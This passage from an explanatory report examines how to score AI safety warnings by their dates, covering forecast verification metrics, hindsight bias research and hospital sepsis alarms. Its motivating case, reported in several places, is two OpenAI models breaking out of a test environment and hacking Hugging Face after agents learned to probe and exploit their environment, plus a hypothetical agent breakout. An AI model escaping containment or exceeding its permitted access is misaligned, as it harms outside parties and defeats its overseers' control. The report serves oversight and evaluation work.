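# Scoring AI safety warnings by whether they were issued before problems became evident

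## What does it mean to score a warning by its date?

Scoring AI safety warnings by date helps show who foresaw a problem with an AI system and who only explained it afterwards. An organisation records its concerns as they arise, with dates that outsiders can check, and somebody later compares the list with events. A warning earns credit if it came before the problem became evident, and the comparison also includes warnings that nothing followed. Weather services call this comparison "verification". The US National Weather Service's *Verification* (2022), a directive to its staff, defines it as matching warnings and forecasts with observations of the weather.

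Evaluation bodies, which test or monitor AI systems and report on their risks, have the most reason to adopt the routine. They include METR, an American nonprofit, and the British government's AI Security Institute.

An incident in July 2026 showed why such a list would help. During internal testing, two OpenAI models broke out of their isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Commentators soon agreed that people had seen it coming. In *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) wrote that safety researchers and policy analysts had been warning of such incidents "for years". Their article doesn't date those warnings or cite any documents, which is normal for a news story but means it can't be used for scoring. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Helen Toner (2026), a former member of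 OpenAI's board, called it an "open secret" among AI developers that they had long expected something of the kind. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check an expectation that insiders shared only in private.

Other writers drew conclusions about whom to believe next. Pueyo, in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, wrote that the hack was "exactly what doomers predicted" and that their other predictions had therefore become more likely. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, quoted a similar remark, that "the people who predicted all this" would probably go on being right. Someone who was right about something surprising does deserve more attention the next time, but this reasoning requires a particular person with a particular set of past statements. "Doomers" are a group, and the members of a large enough group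 will, between them, have predicted nearly everything.

In *How prescient was the early AI safety community*, Luke (2026) tried to check for foresight in documents by asking an AI model to judge four texts from 2006 to 2013. The verdicts were mixed. In Luke's summary, two of the four got the shape of the problem mostly right and the shape of the technology mostly wrong. The texts are public and dated, which makes them better evidence than most claims to foresight. But Luke picked them after the hack and did not vet the model's assessments, and no one had settled beforehand what would count as being right. This leaves the check open to hindsight bias, the tendency to find an event more foreseeable once one knows that it happened.

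### What counts as a warning

In this report, a warning is a statement by an identifiable person or body that a named harm or failure may occur. Many alarming statements don't meet this definition. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported a prediction from "experts" that open-source models would be able to repeat the feat within "a matter of months". That could mean three months or, at a stretch, thirty. The experts also predicted an ability without naming a harm it might cause.

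That makes it a forecast of progress, a statement about what AI systems will be able to do and by when. Such forecasts deserve scoring too, but someone can be right about an ability and wrong about the damage, because safeguards may hold or nobody may want to use the ability. The reverse also happens, as Luke's two texts suggest.

A test result describes what a system did under set conditions, and it stays true whatever happens later. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), mentions a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. That figure alone doesn't show whether anyone will suffer a break-in. The same report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. So an evaluation body that publishes a worrying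 result in March can't count that result alone as a warning of an incident in July. To have warned of the incident, it would also have needed to say which harm it expected to follow.

Signs in a company's records also don't count as a warning until someone turns them into a statement, because before then there is nobody to credit. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own investigation found such signs in a training run, where agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. Calls for regulation don't count as warnings either, because a person can sensibly support a precaution against something that will probably never happen.

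Scoring a warning requires four pieces of information. The first is the source's original wording, because a paraphrase made after the event tends to shift to match what happened. The second is the date, supported by a timestamp, meaning evidence that the text existed in that form no later than a given moment. The third is everything else the same source said. People leave this out most often, and its absence does the most damage, because a body that issued two hundred warnings and quotes one has shown very little. A register of warnings, a dated and complete list that others can audit, solves this problem. The fourth is what happened, judged by a resolution rule, a test fixed in advance that decides whether the warning came true. Without one, a body that warned of "serious loss of control" can argue for years about whether a given mishap was serious.

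### Warnings and events in one table

Suppose an evaluation body follows 50 AI systems for a year. For each system, it either warns that the system will breach its test environment within the year or issues no warning. At the end of the year, the counts are as follows.

| | Breach | No breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 6 hits | 4 false alarms | 10 |
| **No warning** | 2 misses | 38 correct silences | 40 |
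| **Total** | 8 | 42 | 50 |

A hit is an event that someone warned of, a miss is an event that nobody warned of, and a false alarm is a warning with no event after it. If there was neither a warning nor an event, staying silent was correct. Meteorologists use the same four categories. A guide to checking forecasts on the website of CAWCR, an Australian weather research body, illustrates them with a made-up year of daily rain forecasts containing 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 dry days correctly forecast.

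Three figures come straight out of the table.

- The **hit rate** is the share of events that were preceded by a warning: 6 of 8, or 75%. Medicine calls it sensitivity.
- The **positive predictive value** is the share of warnings that the event followed: 6 of 10, or 60%. Meteorologists call it the success ratio.
- The **base rate** is how often the event happens, whether or not anyone warns: 8 of 50, or 16%. Training slides from the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (2018) write it as (a + c)/n, which is hits plus misses over all cases.

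In the rain example the hit rate is 78% and the positive predictive value 68%.

No single figure is enough, because each is easy to inflate. CAWCR points out that forecasters can artificially raise their hit rate just by saying "yes" more often, and a body that warned about all 50 systems would have a hit rate of 100%. But its positive predictive value would fall to 16%, the base rate, so its warnings would give no information about which systems to worry about.

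Counting correct calls is no better. The body in the table was right about 44 systems out of 50, or 88%. A body that never warned would have been useless, yet right about 42, or 84%. The National Weather Service directive gives the example of a location where gusts stay below 20 knots 80% of the time. A forecaster who always predicts weak gusts there will be right 80% of the time but will have shown what the directive calls "zero skill".

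Comparing warnings with the base rate also gives little credit to those that are bound to come true. "At least one AI agent will do something its developer did not intend this year" would almost certainly come true in any recent year. A similar example in the directive is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value.

After an incident, the public usually sees only the hits in this table, and often only one of them. Nobody can calculate any of the three figures from the hits alone. The hit rate also requires the misses, the positive predictive value requires the false alarms, and the base rate requires all of these plus the correct silences. Correct silences are hard to count for AI. A rain forecaster can be scored on each of the 365 days in a year, but there is no agreed list of occasions on which an AI system might have caused a disaster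 and didn't. The invented example avoids this problem only by fixing the 50 systems at the start.

### Lead time

A warning's lead time is the number of days from the warning to the evident date, when the problem counts as known. If a body warns on 3 March and the problem becomes evident on 2 June, the lead time is 91 days. A warning issued after the evident date has a negative lead time, which also happens in weather forecasting. In *NWS tornado warnings with zero or negative lead times*, Brotzge and Erickson (2008) found that US forecasters issued slightly more than 10% of their tornado warnings between 2000 and 2004 as the tornado formed or some minutes later.

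People can disagree a good deal about when a problem became evident, even for tornadoes and hailstorms. In one example from the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, forecasters issue a warning at minute 0 and the first report of severe weather comes in at minute 25, so the official lead time is 25 minutes. But the storm had been severe since minute 10, so people in its path had only 10 minutes, and the official figure is 15 minutes too long. Researchers at IDA, an American research institute, noted that the reported average lead time for tornadoes also rises when a tornado lasts longer, even if the gap between first warning and touchdown stays the same. The inspector general's office at the Department of Commerce, which houses the weather service, found the published definition of the lead-time measure inaccurate.

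An AI incident does not become evident to everyone at once, and the people who learn of it first may have reasons to keep quiet. Suppose a developer's engineers discover a breach on 10 May, an outside body warns of such a breach on 20 May, and the company announces it on 1 June. The warning's lead time is 12 days measured against public knowledge and minus 10 days measured against the engineers' knowledge. Both figures are correct. If the outside body knew nothing of the discovery, it may have shown real foresight, though its warning came too late to help the engineers. It may also have heard a rumour. A lead time therefore means little without a statement of whose knowledge set the evident date.

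### Warnings with probabilities

The word "may" in a warning can stand for 5% or 95%. A body that states a probability gives its audience more to act on and its critics more to check. If it gave a breach a 30% chance and the breach happened, that one case can't show whether the estimate was wrong. A set of warnings can be checked for calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a body gives 20 different warnings a probability of 30% each, about 6 of them should come true.

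The usual overall measure comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. The checking of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, wrote Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, partly because nobody could agree on a scale of goodness. The score that now carries his name is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened. In the notation of the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*:

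Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of predictions, f is the stated probability, and o is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an organization gives one breach a probability of 0.8 and it happens, and gives another a probability of 0.3 and it doesn't. The squared differences are 0.04 and 0.09, and the Brier score is their mean, 0.065. Giving every event a probability of 0.5 always results in a score of 0.25.

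Unlike calibration, the Brier score measures how well a body distinguishes systems that will have breaches from those that won't. In the example of 50 systems, one body gives every system a 16% chance of a breach. Eight have breaches, so the body is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't show which systems to watch. Its Brier score is 0.134. A second body gives 60% to the ten systems in the "warning" row and 5% to the other forty. It is also perfectly calibrated, since 6 of the 10 and 2 of the 40 have breaches, but it gets a better Brier score of 0.086 because it separates the riskier systems from the rest.

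### Who issues warnings, and to whom

Kahn and Forlini's article includes most kinds of people who warn about AI. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which evaluates models for several AI companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is an academic at Cambridge. Connor Leahy campaigns for Control AI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent extinction by superintelligent AI, and Peter Wallich used to work at the AI Security Institute. Developers' own safety teams also issue warnings. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Employees also issue warnings in their own names. More than 1,100 people at frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter on 28 July 2026 calling for US government action, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second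 account during model testing* (2026).

Sceptics can question the motives of each of these groups. Campaigners have a cause, and evaluation bodies may have the companies as clients. Kahn and Forlini wrote that many people take the companies' own warnings for marketing, since a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "fearmongering" to get rules that would suit it. Such suspicions may be fair, but people with an interest in the answer can still be right, and arguing about their motives won't show how often they are right.

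Governments have to decide before the evidence is complete, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Officials can rarely check a warning directly, so they have to go by its source. A warning from the body in the table raises the estimated chance of a breach from 16% to 60%, if that body's record holds up, while a warning from a body that warns about every system leaves the estimate at 16%.

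## Why is a warning given beforehand worth more than an explanation given afterwards?

After an incident, many people can explain why it happened, and some of them will be right. Their explanations help engineers prevent the next one. But because of hindsight bias, these explanations are poor evidence that the same people could have predicted the incident. Psychologists have been measuring this bias since the 1970s, both in students and in professionals who review accidents.

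### Knowing the ending

The founding experiments are in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying how the event ended, but each group got a different ending, so three of the four were false. All the students then estimated, from the information in the account, how likely each ending had been. These are the average estimates, with 20 students in each group.

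| Ending | Students who read no ending | Students who read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students judged each ending more likely if they believed it had happened. The probabilities that the four groups gave to the endings they believed had happened added up to 171%, although everyone was judging the same account and a war can end in only one of these ways.

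Fischhoff did the same with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases, which made 24 comparisons in all. In every comparison, the estimate was higher among students who knew the ending, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. But nearly 30% of those students rated the ending no higher than the average student who didn't know it, and only 2.1% called it certain.

Fischhoff's next two experiments showed that students couldn't put a known ending out of their minds when asked to, and that they credited other people with their own hindsight. In the second experiment, 80 students read an ending and had to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated that ending 9.2 points higher than students who really didn't know it, which was not significantly less than the original 10.8. In the third, students guessed how others who hadn't seen an ending had answered. Those who knew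 an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. Fischhoff conceded that students in the first experiment might have had good reason to raise their estimates, since a Gurkha victory could be evidence that mountains favour defenders more than they had supposed, but this doesn't explain the later results. An analyst who says after a breach that anyone could have seen it coming may be making the same mistake as the students.

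### Misremembered predictions

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, an early version of a 1975 article, tested whether people remember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, students gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. They didn't know they would be questioned again. After the trips, between about two weeks and several months after the original predictions, the researchers asked them to give the same figures again, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten.

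About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The evidence was much weaker for events they believed had not happened, where only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which could easily be chance. The sample was also flawed, because only 53% of the original students were in class for the second round, and many of the rest didn't reply to the questionnaires the researchers posted to them.

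Students believed that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had happened, along with 16% of the events they had given a 5% chance. But when the researchers used the probabilities students remembered giving, hardly any event rated below 30% seemed to have happened. The students had forgotten most of their surprises, which were the best reason to doubt their next predictions.

This matters for the "open secret" that Helen Toner described. A developer who in 2024 gave something like the Hugging Face hack a 10% chance could sincerely remember, in August 2026, having thought it quite likely.

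Writing a prediction down doesn't seem to keep the writer's memory accurate either. Fischhoff and Beyth also questioned students who had made no predictions and only said, after the trips, what they would have predicted. These students showed much the same bias, though the comparison was less sensitive. More recently, Blank, Bernstein and colleagues, in *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, compared scientists who had preregistered their studies, recording their predictions before seeing the results, with scientists who hadn't. Preregistration made no difference to how expected the results seemed afterwards. The correlation among 351 people presenting conference posters was −.01, according to Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*. The scientists had chosen whether to preregister, so this was not a controlled trial, but it suggests that the benefit of a written warning comes from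 people going back to read it.

### How large the effect is

Psychologists usually report the size of such effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual answers. With a *d* of 0.4, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of the people who don't.

In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues repeated two of the classic experiments. They reran Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people try to ignore the ending, with 890 participants and found an average *d* of 0.60, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. They also reran an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff's 1977 paper on how people react to scientific results, with 608 participants, and found an average *d* of 0.40, according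 to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

Some replications have failed. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who didn't. The pooled effect across all their comparisons was only *d* = 0.12. FORRT lists another failed replication, by Pinto (2024), but its title and wording are so similar to those of Seda and colleagues that both may report the same data.

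Meta-analyses of the wider literature found effects in between. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of .17 between knowing the outcome and judging it more likely, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a *d* of 0.39. The effect was larger for general-knowledge ("almanac") questions than for real events and case histories, which are more like AI incidents.

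So the bias is probably real but modest on average. A given person who claims to have seen an incident coming may be right, but nobody can tell from the claim how much hindsight has gone into it. Asking more people won't help much, because their errors tend to go in the same direction and don't cancel out. The bias also doesn't depend on people wanting to look clever. Fischhoff's students had no stake in the outcome of the Gurkha war, and Christensen-Szalanski and Willham thought the pattern of results had more to do with how people think than with their motives.

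### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Hindsight bias changes how likely an event seems to have been. Outcome bias is the tendency to think worse of a decision because it ended badly, even when the person judging it knows exactly how risky it was.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that stopped him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died. They knew in both versions that the risk was 8%, so they didn't have to estimate it, which left little room for hindsight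 bias.

Twenty students is a small sample, and each saw both versions of a case, so some could remember their first answer and repeat it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, reran the bypass case with 692 people who each saw one version. The outcome had a large effect on how they rated the decision, with a *d* of 0.77 to 1.1 depending on whether the patient or the physician had made it. The *d* was still 0.64 among participants who said outcomes shouldn't count.

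Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments comes close to the question of whom to trust after an incident. They asked students in Baron's class on decision-making to imagine a game in which a fellow student chose a deck of cards for both of them, and a red card won them $20 each. The fellow student first chose a deck with an unknown mix of red and black, then switched to an ordinary deck. When he won both times, 13 of the 29 students became more willing to let him choose again and one became less willing. When he lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 less. Yet the loser had chosen slightly better, because drawing a black card from the unknown deck gave him a reason to abandon it, whereas the winner had just drawn a red one and had a reason to stay.

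People who reward whoever was right about the last AI incident may be rewarding luck. A warning issued for bad reasons can turn out to be right, and someone who carefully put the risk at 5% can look wrong because the incident happened anyway.

Warnings can still be scored by events despite Baron and Hershey's objection, which applies when the judge already knows everything the decision-maker knew, so the outcome adds nothing. They accept outcomes as legitimate evidence when the judge lacks some of that knowledge. Outsiders assessing an evaluation body are usually in this position, because they can't see what its staff knew or how well they reasoned. They can learn very little from a single outcome, but a good deal more from fifty, including the false alarms.

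### How incident reviews go wrong

These biases might matter less if experts were immune to them. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested 112 practising anaesthetists on 21 real cases in which a patient was harmed. They wrote a second version of each case, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one became temporary. The anaesthetists, who didn't know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate or less than appropriate, or said they couldn't judge.

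Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28, even though the care described was the same. The anaesthetists were judging ordinary work in their own field. The effect was significant in only 15 of the 21 pairs.

Later studies of doctors also found hindsight bias. *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, from St Emlyn's, describes a survey by Banham-Hall and Stevens (2019) in which clinicians reviewing case notes were in some cases much more critical of identical care when the patient had died. The effect did not appear in a case of chest pain, and senior clinicians were as prone to the bias as junior ones. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and Sherbino (2016) asked physicians from a society for improving diagnosis to look for cognitive biases in other doctors' reasoning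 in eight ambiguous cases. The physicians reported twice as many biases when the outcome implied a wrong diagnosis, so their findings partly reflected their own hindsight bias.

A reviewer of an incident also has to decide where to look. The natural method is to start with the harm and work backwards. Fischhoff compared this to solving a maze from the exit, which can hide how someone coming from the entrance might have got lost. He also found that students' beliefs about the outcome affected how relevant they judged details of the Gurkha account to be. On a seven-point scale, students who believed the British had won gave a rating of 5.78 to the sentence saying that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", compared with 4.11 from those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

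The idea for these experiments came partly from Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, which Fischhoff said in a later recollection, *Hindsight bias*, had strongly influenced him. The book examined how people came to blame the navy's commander for missing signals that had been buried in noise.

Noise of this kind can mislead a review. Suppose an AI laboratory's monitoring software flags 208 odd test runs in a year, and in June an agent breaks out of its test environment. Reviewers read the logs for the two weeks before the breach and find eight flags, including two runs in which an agent had probed its network settings. Their report accurately describes the eight flags but calls them missed warning signs. Since 208 flags a year is eight per fortnight, the weeks before the breach were ordinary, and the flags gave nobody a reason to expect trouble in June rather than in March. If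 the usual number had been one per fortnight, eight would have been a signal. Reviewers who read only the logs from before the breach can't tell which of these situations they are looking at.

The signs in OpenAI's training records raise the same question. After the July 2026 intrusion, the company wrote of "the benefit of hindsight."

Mistakes caused by hindsight can harm the people under review. *Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein et al., 2016) discusses the 2009 earthquake that killed 300 people in L'Aquila, Italy. Six days earlier, a group of experts had met to assess the risk. In 2012 a court sentenced them to six years in prison for failing to warn the public, a verdict the paper attributes to hindsight. The prosecutors, however, said that the group had given false reassurance, which is a more serious complaint than failing to predict an earthquake. In 2014 an appeals court acquitted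 the six scientists and reduced the sentence of the seventh defendant, a government official.

### Four remedies

Telling reviewers to beware of hindsight bias seems to do little. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not report smaller effects than other studies. That comparison combines good and bad methods, so it doesn't show how well any particular method works.

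The most direct remedy is to hide the outcome from the reviewers. This could help a lot, since the outcome alone shifted the anaesthetists' ratings by around 30 points. Hospitals can do it by removing the last page of a file. Hiding the outcome of a famous AI incident is harder, because any qualified reviewer will have read about it. An AI model asked to grade old predictions has the same problem if its training data covered the outcome. Even with an unfamiliar file, reviewers can guess that something went wrong, since people rarely review a file otherwise.

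Another approach is to reconstruct what people knew at the time. Baron and Hershey recommend looking at a bad decision again from the decision-maker's position when it was made. In Fischhoff's second experiment, students who tried to answer as if they didn't know the outcome reduced the bias by less than two points, so imagination isn't enough. Dated emails, test reports and meeting notes give reviewers firmer evidence, but someone who knows the outcome still has to choose which of the many documents to include. Choosing them by a mechanical rule, such as including everything a given team received that week, would help.

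Reviewers can correct for the missing noise with a control sample. In the invented laboratory, they could pick 19 uneventful fortnights at random, add the one before the breach, remove the dates, and ask colleagues who don't know which is which to rate how alarming each one looks. If the fortnight before the breach doesn't stand out, the staff had little to notice. Medical researchers use the same logic when they compare patients with similar healthy people. The case for doing this in incident reviews rests more on arithmetic than on trials, and one incident can't settle much, because a colleague guessing at random would still pick the right fortnight one time in twenty.

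The last remedy, asking reviewers for reasons why the outcome might not have happened, has the best direct evidence. Arkes and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, found that neuropsychologists showed less bias when they gave a reason for each possible diagnosis of a patient before estimating how likely the correct one had seemed. But Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that asking for too many reasons could increase the bias. People who had to think of ten ways things might have turned out differently found it difficult, and apparently concluded that the actual outcome had been hard to avoid. Asking for two or three reasons is probably better than asking for ten.

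All of these are worth trying after an accident, since investigators can't go back and ask for a prediction. A warning written beforehand doesn't need them, because its author didn't know the outcome.

### Does the date matter in itself?

Some philosophers would say that all this shows only that people are unreliable, and that the date of a claim doesn't affect whether the evidence supports it. They distinguish prediction, where a theory implies a result its author didn't yet have, from accommodation, where the author built the theory to fit a known result. The dispute goes back at least to the nineteenth century, when William Whewell argued that successful predictions gave a theory special support and John Stuart Mill replied that they mainly impressed the ignorant. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability*, called the peculiar virtue of prediction "altogether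 imaginary".

The case against dates is simple. Take a hypothesis H, that agents trained to solve hard security tasks will attack outside systems when this helps them to score well, and evidence E, that two of them did. Bayes' rule gives the probability of H in the light of E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(E | H) is how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, P(H) is how plausible the hypothesis was without that evidence, and P(E) is how likely the evidence was overall. The formula does not include the date on which somebody thought of H. If two researchers propose the same hypothesis, one in 2024 and one in August 2026, the intrusion supports both equally. It would be odd if a hypothesis became less credible because its author turned out to have written it a month later than people thought.

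The best-known example on the other side is the periodic table. Dmitri Mendeleev's table fitted the sixty-odd known elements, and he used it to predict new ones, including gallium and scandium, which others then discovered. Peter Lipton, in *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991), took scientists' reaction to show that these two predictions had counted for more than the table's fit with all the known elements. Historians have questioned this. The Royal Society awarded its 1882 Davy Medal to both Mendeleev and Lothar Meyer, who was not known for such predictions.

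Lipton's explanation of why predictions might deserve more credit survives that objection. People who already know the result have a motive to fudge, which is Lipton's term for bending a theory until it fits, for instance by adding special assumptions. People who don't know the result can't do this because they don't know which way to bend the theory. Readers often can't see the fudging, and the author may not have noticed it either, so the date gives readers indirect evidence about the quality of the theory. They could ignore the date if they could see every fudge. Medical researchers have a similar reason for hiding from doctors which patients received the drug.

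Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, made the idea more precise with the help of curve fitting. Suppose ten measurements lie roughly along a straight line. A line has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its height, and will miss most of the points by a little. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can go through all ten points exactly, but it will usually be badly wrong about the eleventh, because it has followed the random errors in the first ten. Statisticians call this overfitting. One way to guard against it, due to Hirotugu Akaike, is to give each type of curve the score

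log L − k

where L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting curve of that type and k is how many adjustable numbers it has. A more complicated curve has to fit considerably better to make up for its larger k.

Hitchcock and Sober imagined two researchers, Annie Accommodator, who sees all the data before she chooses a curve, and Penny Predictor, who chooses hers from part of the data and predicts the rest. If we know nothing else, Penny's success is a good reason to trust her curve, because an overfitted one would probably have failed. Annie's close fit is less reassuring. But if we can see that Annie used Akaike's score or something like it, we no longer have this reason to prefer Penny's curve. Annie's may even be better, since she had more data. On this view, prediction is often better than accommodation, but only because it is evidence of how the author arrived at the theory.

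This position seems the most convincing in the dispute, and it applies well to warnings about AI. Someone explaining the Hugging Face intrusion in August 2026 already knew that it involved two models, that it began during internal testing, and which company the models had attacked. An explanation can include a separate cause for each of these facts, and readers can't count the adjustable parameters in prose. The evaluation bodies that issue warnings rarely have a formal model that others could inspect for overfitting. An official reading two confident accounts of why agents break out can't easily tell which would have worked as a prediction, but can check which was written beforehand.

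The argument from Bayes' rule concerns how far the evidence supports the theory H, but a reader of warnings usually wants to know how good a particular body is at forecasting trouble. The date of a warning matters for that question. In the invented year of 50 AI systems, the body warned about ten, including six of the eight that later had breaches. A body choosing ten systems at random would do that well about once in 3,200 attempts. If the body had instead drawn up its list the following January, it could have included all eight without knowing anything about AI, so the list would not be evidence of skill even if it were identical to the earlier one.

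Some researchers still think the importance of timing is exaggerated. Szollosi and Donkin, in *Is preregistration worthwhile?*, argue that how much a statistical test can reveal depends entirely on how well the statistical model matches the theory behind it, and that writing the plan down early doesn't improve the match. Their point applies to warnings too. If a body misunderstands how AI agents fail, dating its statements won't correct the misunderstanding, although a series of dated warnings that proved wrong would make it easier for others to see. Maziarz (2026), in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, accepts that preregistration limits researchers' freedom to adjust their analysis afterwards, but points out that it doesn't change their incentives. Similarly, an evaluation body that dates its warnings can't change them to fit events, but it still has a reason to pick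 easy ones.

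## What have hospital alarms taught about testing early warnings?

Hospitals have tested automated warnings on hundreds of thousands of patients, and the results show how a warning system can earn good scores without giving anyone new information. The best-studied systems warn of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Sepsis plays a part in about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment improves a patient's chances, but the first symptoms are vague, so many hospitals run software that checks each patient's electronic record every 15 or 20 minutes, calculates a risk score, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

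Researchers usually grade this software by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. The AUROC is convenient for comparing models because it doesn't depend on where a hospital sets its alarm threshold, or directly on how common sepsis is. But a model with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when few patients have sepsis.

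### Five grades of testing

An AUROC of 0.85 can be impressive or nearly worthless, depending on how researchers tested the model. The least demanding test measures how well a model fits the records its developers built it from. Like Annie Accommodator, the developers already had the data when they built the model, so it may overfit.

Developers can guard against this by setting some records aside and testing the finished model on them. Yu, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting*, built a model from three-quarters of the patients in a St. Louis hospital's records and tested it on the remaining quarter, where its AUROC was 0.86.

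Even this test relied on hindsight. For each patient with sepsis, the researchers used a single prediction from six hours before onset, and nobody on a ward knows when that is. So they also replayed the held-out stays hour by hour, as if the software had been running at the time. It raised an alarm in 3,532 stays, and the patient had sepsis in 388 of them, a positive predictive value of 11%. That is more than three times the base rate of about 3%, so the alarms carried information, although most of them were false.

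The next grade is a test at another hospital, where patients, equipment and habits differ. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) applied a model trained on American intensive-care records to 40,132 admissions in Berlin. Its AUROC was 0.84 on held-out American data and 0.67 in Berlin. Some of the drop may come from the records rather than the patients, because the Berlin data lacked laboratory cultures and the researchers had to infer infections from courses of antibiotics.

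In silent running, the fourth grade, the software scores patients who are in the hospital now, but the staff don't see the scores. This is prospective validation, because nobody knows the outcomes yet. Hiding the scores also prevents an alarm from changing the outcome it predicts. Researchers can analyse the scores months later and still test foresight fairly, because the software recorded each score before the outcome was known. Papers often call such studies "retrospective" because the analysis came later, but a test of foresight depends on when the software made the predictions.

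The last grade is a trial of whether patients do better when staff can see the alarms. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024) ran such a trial in five Saudi hospitals and reported it in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*. Their alarm went off when a patient's record showed at least two of three danger signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and a changed mental state) within 12 hours. At first it ran silently on all 45 wards. The researchers then made it visible on five wards at a time, in random order, until staff on every ward could see it.

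According to a summary by Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days with visible alarms, compared with 3.1% with silent ones. But the visible alarms came later by design, and so coincided with more of the Covid-19 pandemic. After adjusting for the ward and the period, the researchers found that visible alarms cut the risk of death by 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 23%. They had committed to this kind of adjusted comparison in advance, in *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, which makes the result more credible because they are less likely to have chosen the method to produce a benefit. The result still depends on whether they modelled the pandemic correctly. Patients on wards with visible alarms also had more infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that often follows antibiotics, and more of them started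 dialysis or similar treatment.

A trial of this kind tests the alarm and the staff's response together. *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality*, a summary of the trial, reports that deaths also fell among patients with no documented infection. Perhaps the alarm helped mainly by prompting staff to check on very sick patients. An alarm can therefore save lives without predicting sepsis well, and even an accurate alarm may save nobody if staff ignore it.

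Such trials are rare. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* combined 36 studies, only six of which assigned patients or wards at random. The pooled estimate was a 29% lower risk of death, about twice the benefit in the Saudi trial, but the weaker studies may have inflated that estimate.

Claims about AI warnings rarely get beyond the second grade of evidence. If an evaluation body says after an incident that its method would have flagged the danger, it is reporting a retrospective validation on a single case, often one that its staff had in mind when they designed the method.

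### A widely used alarm

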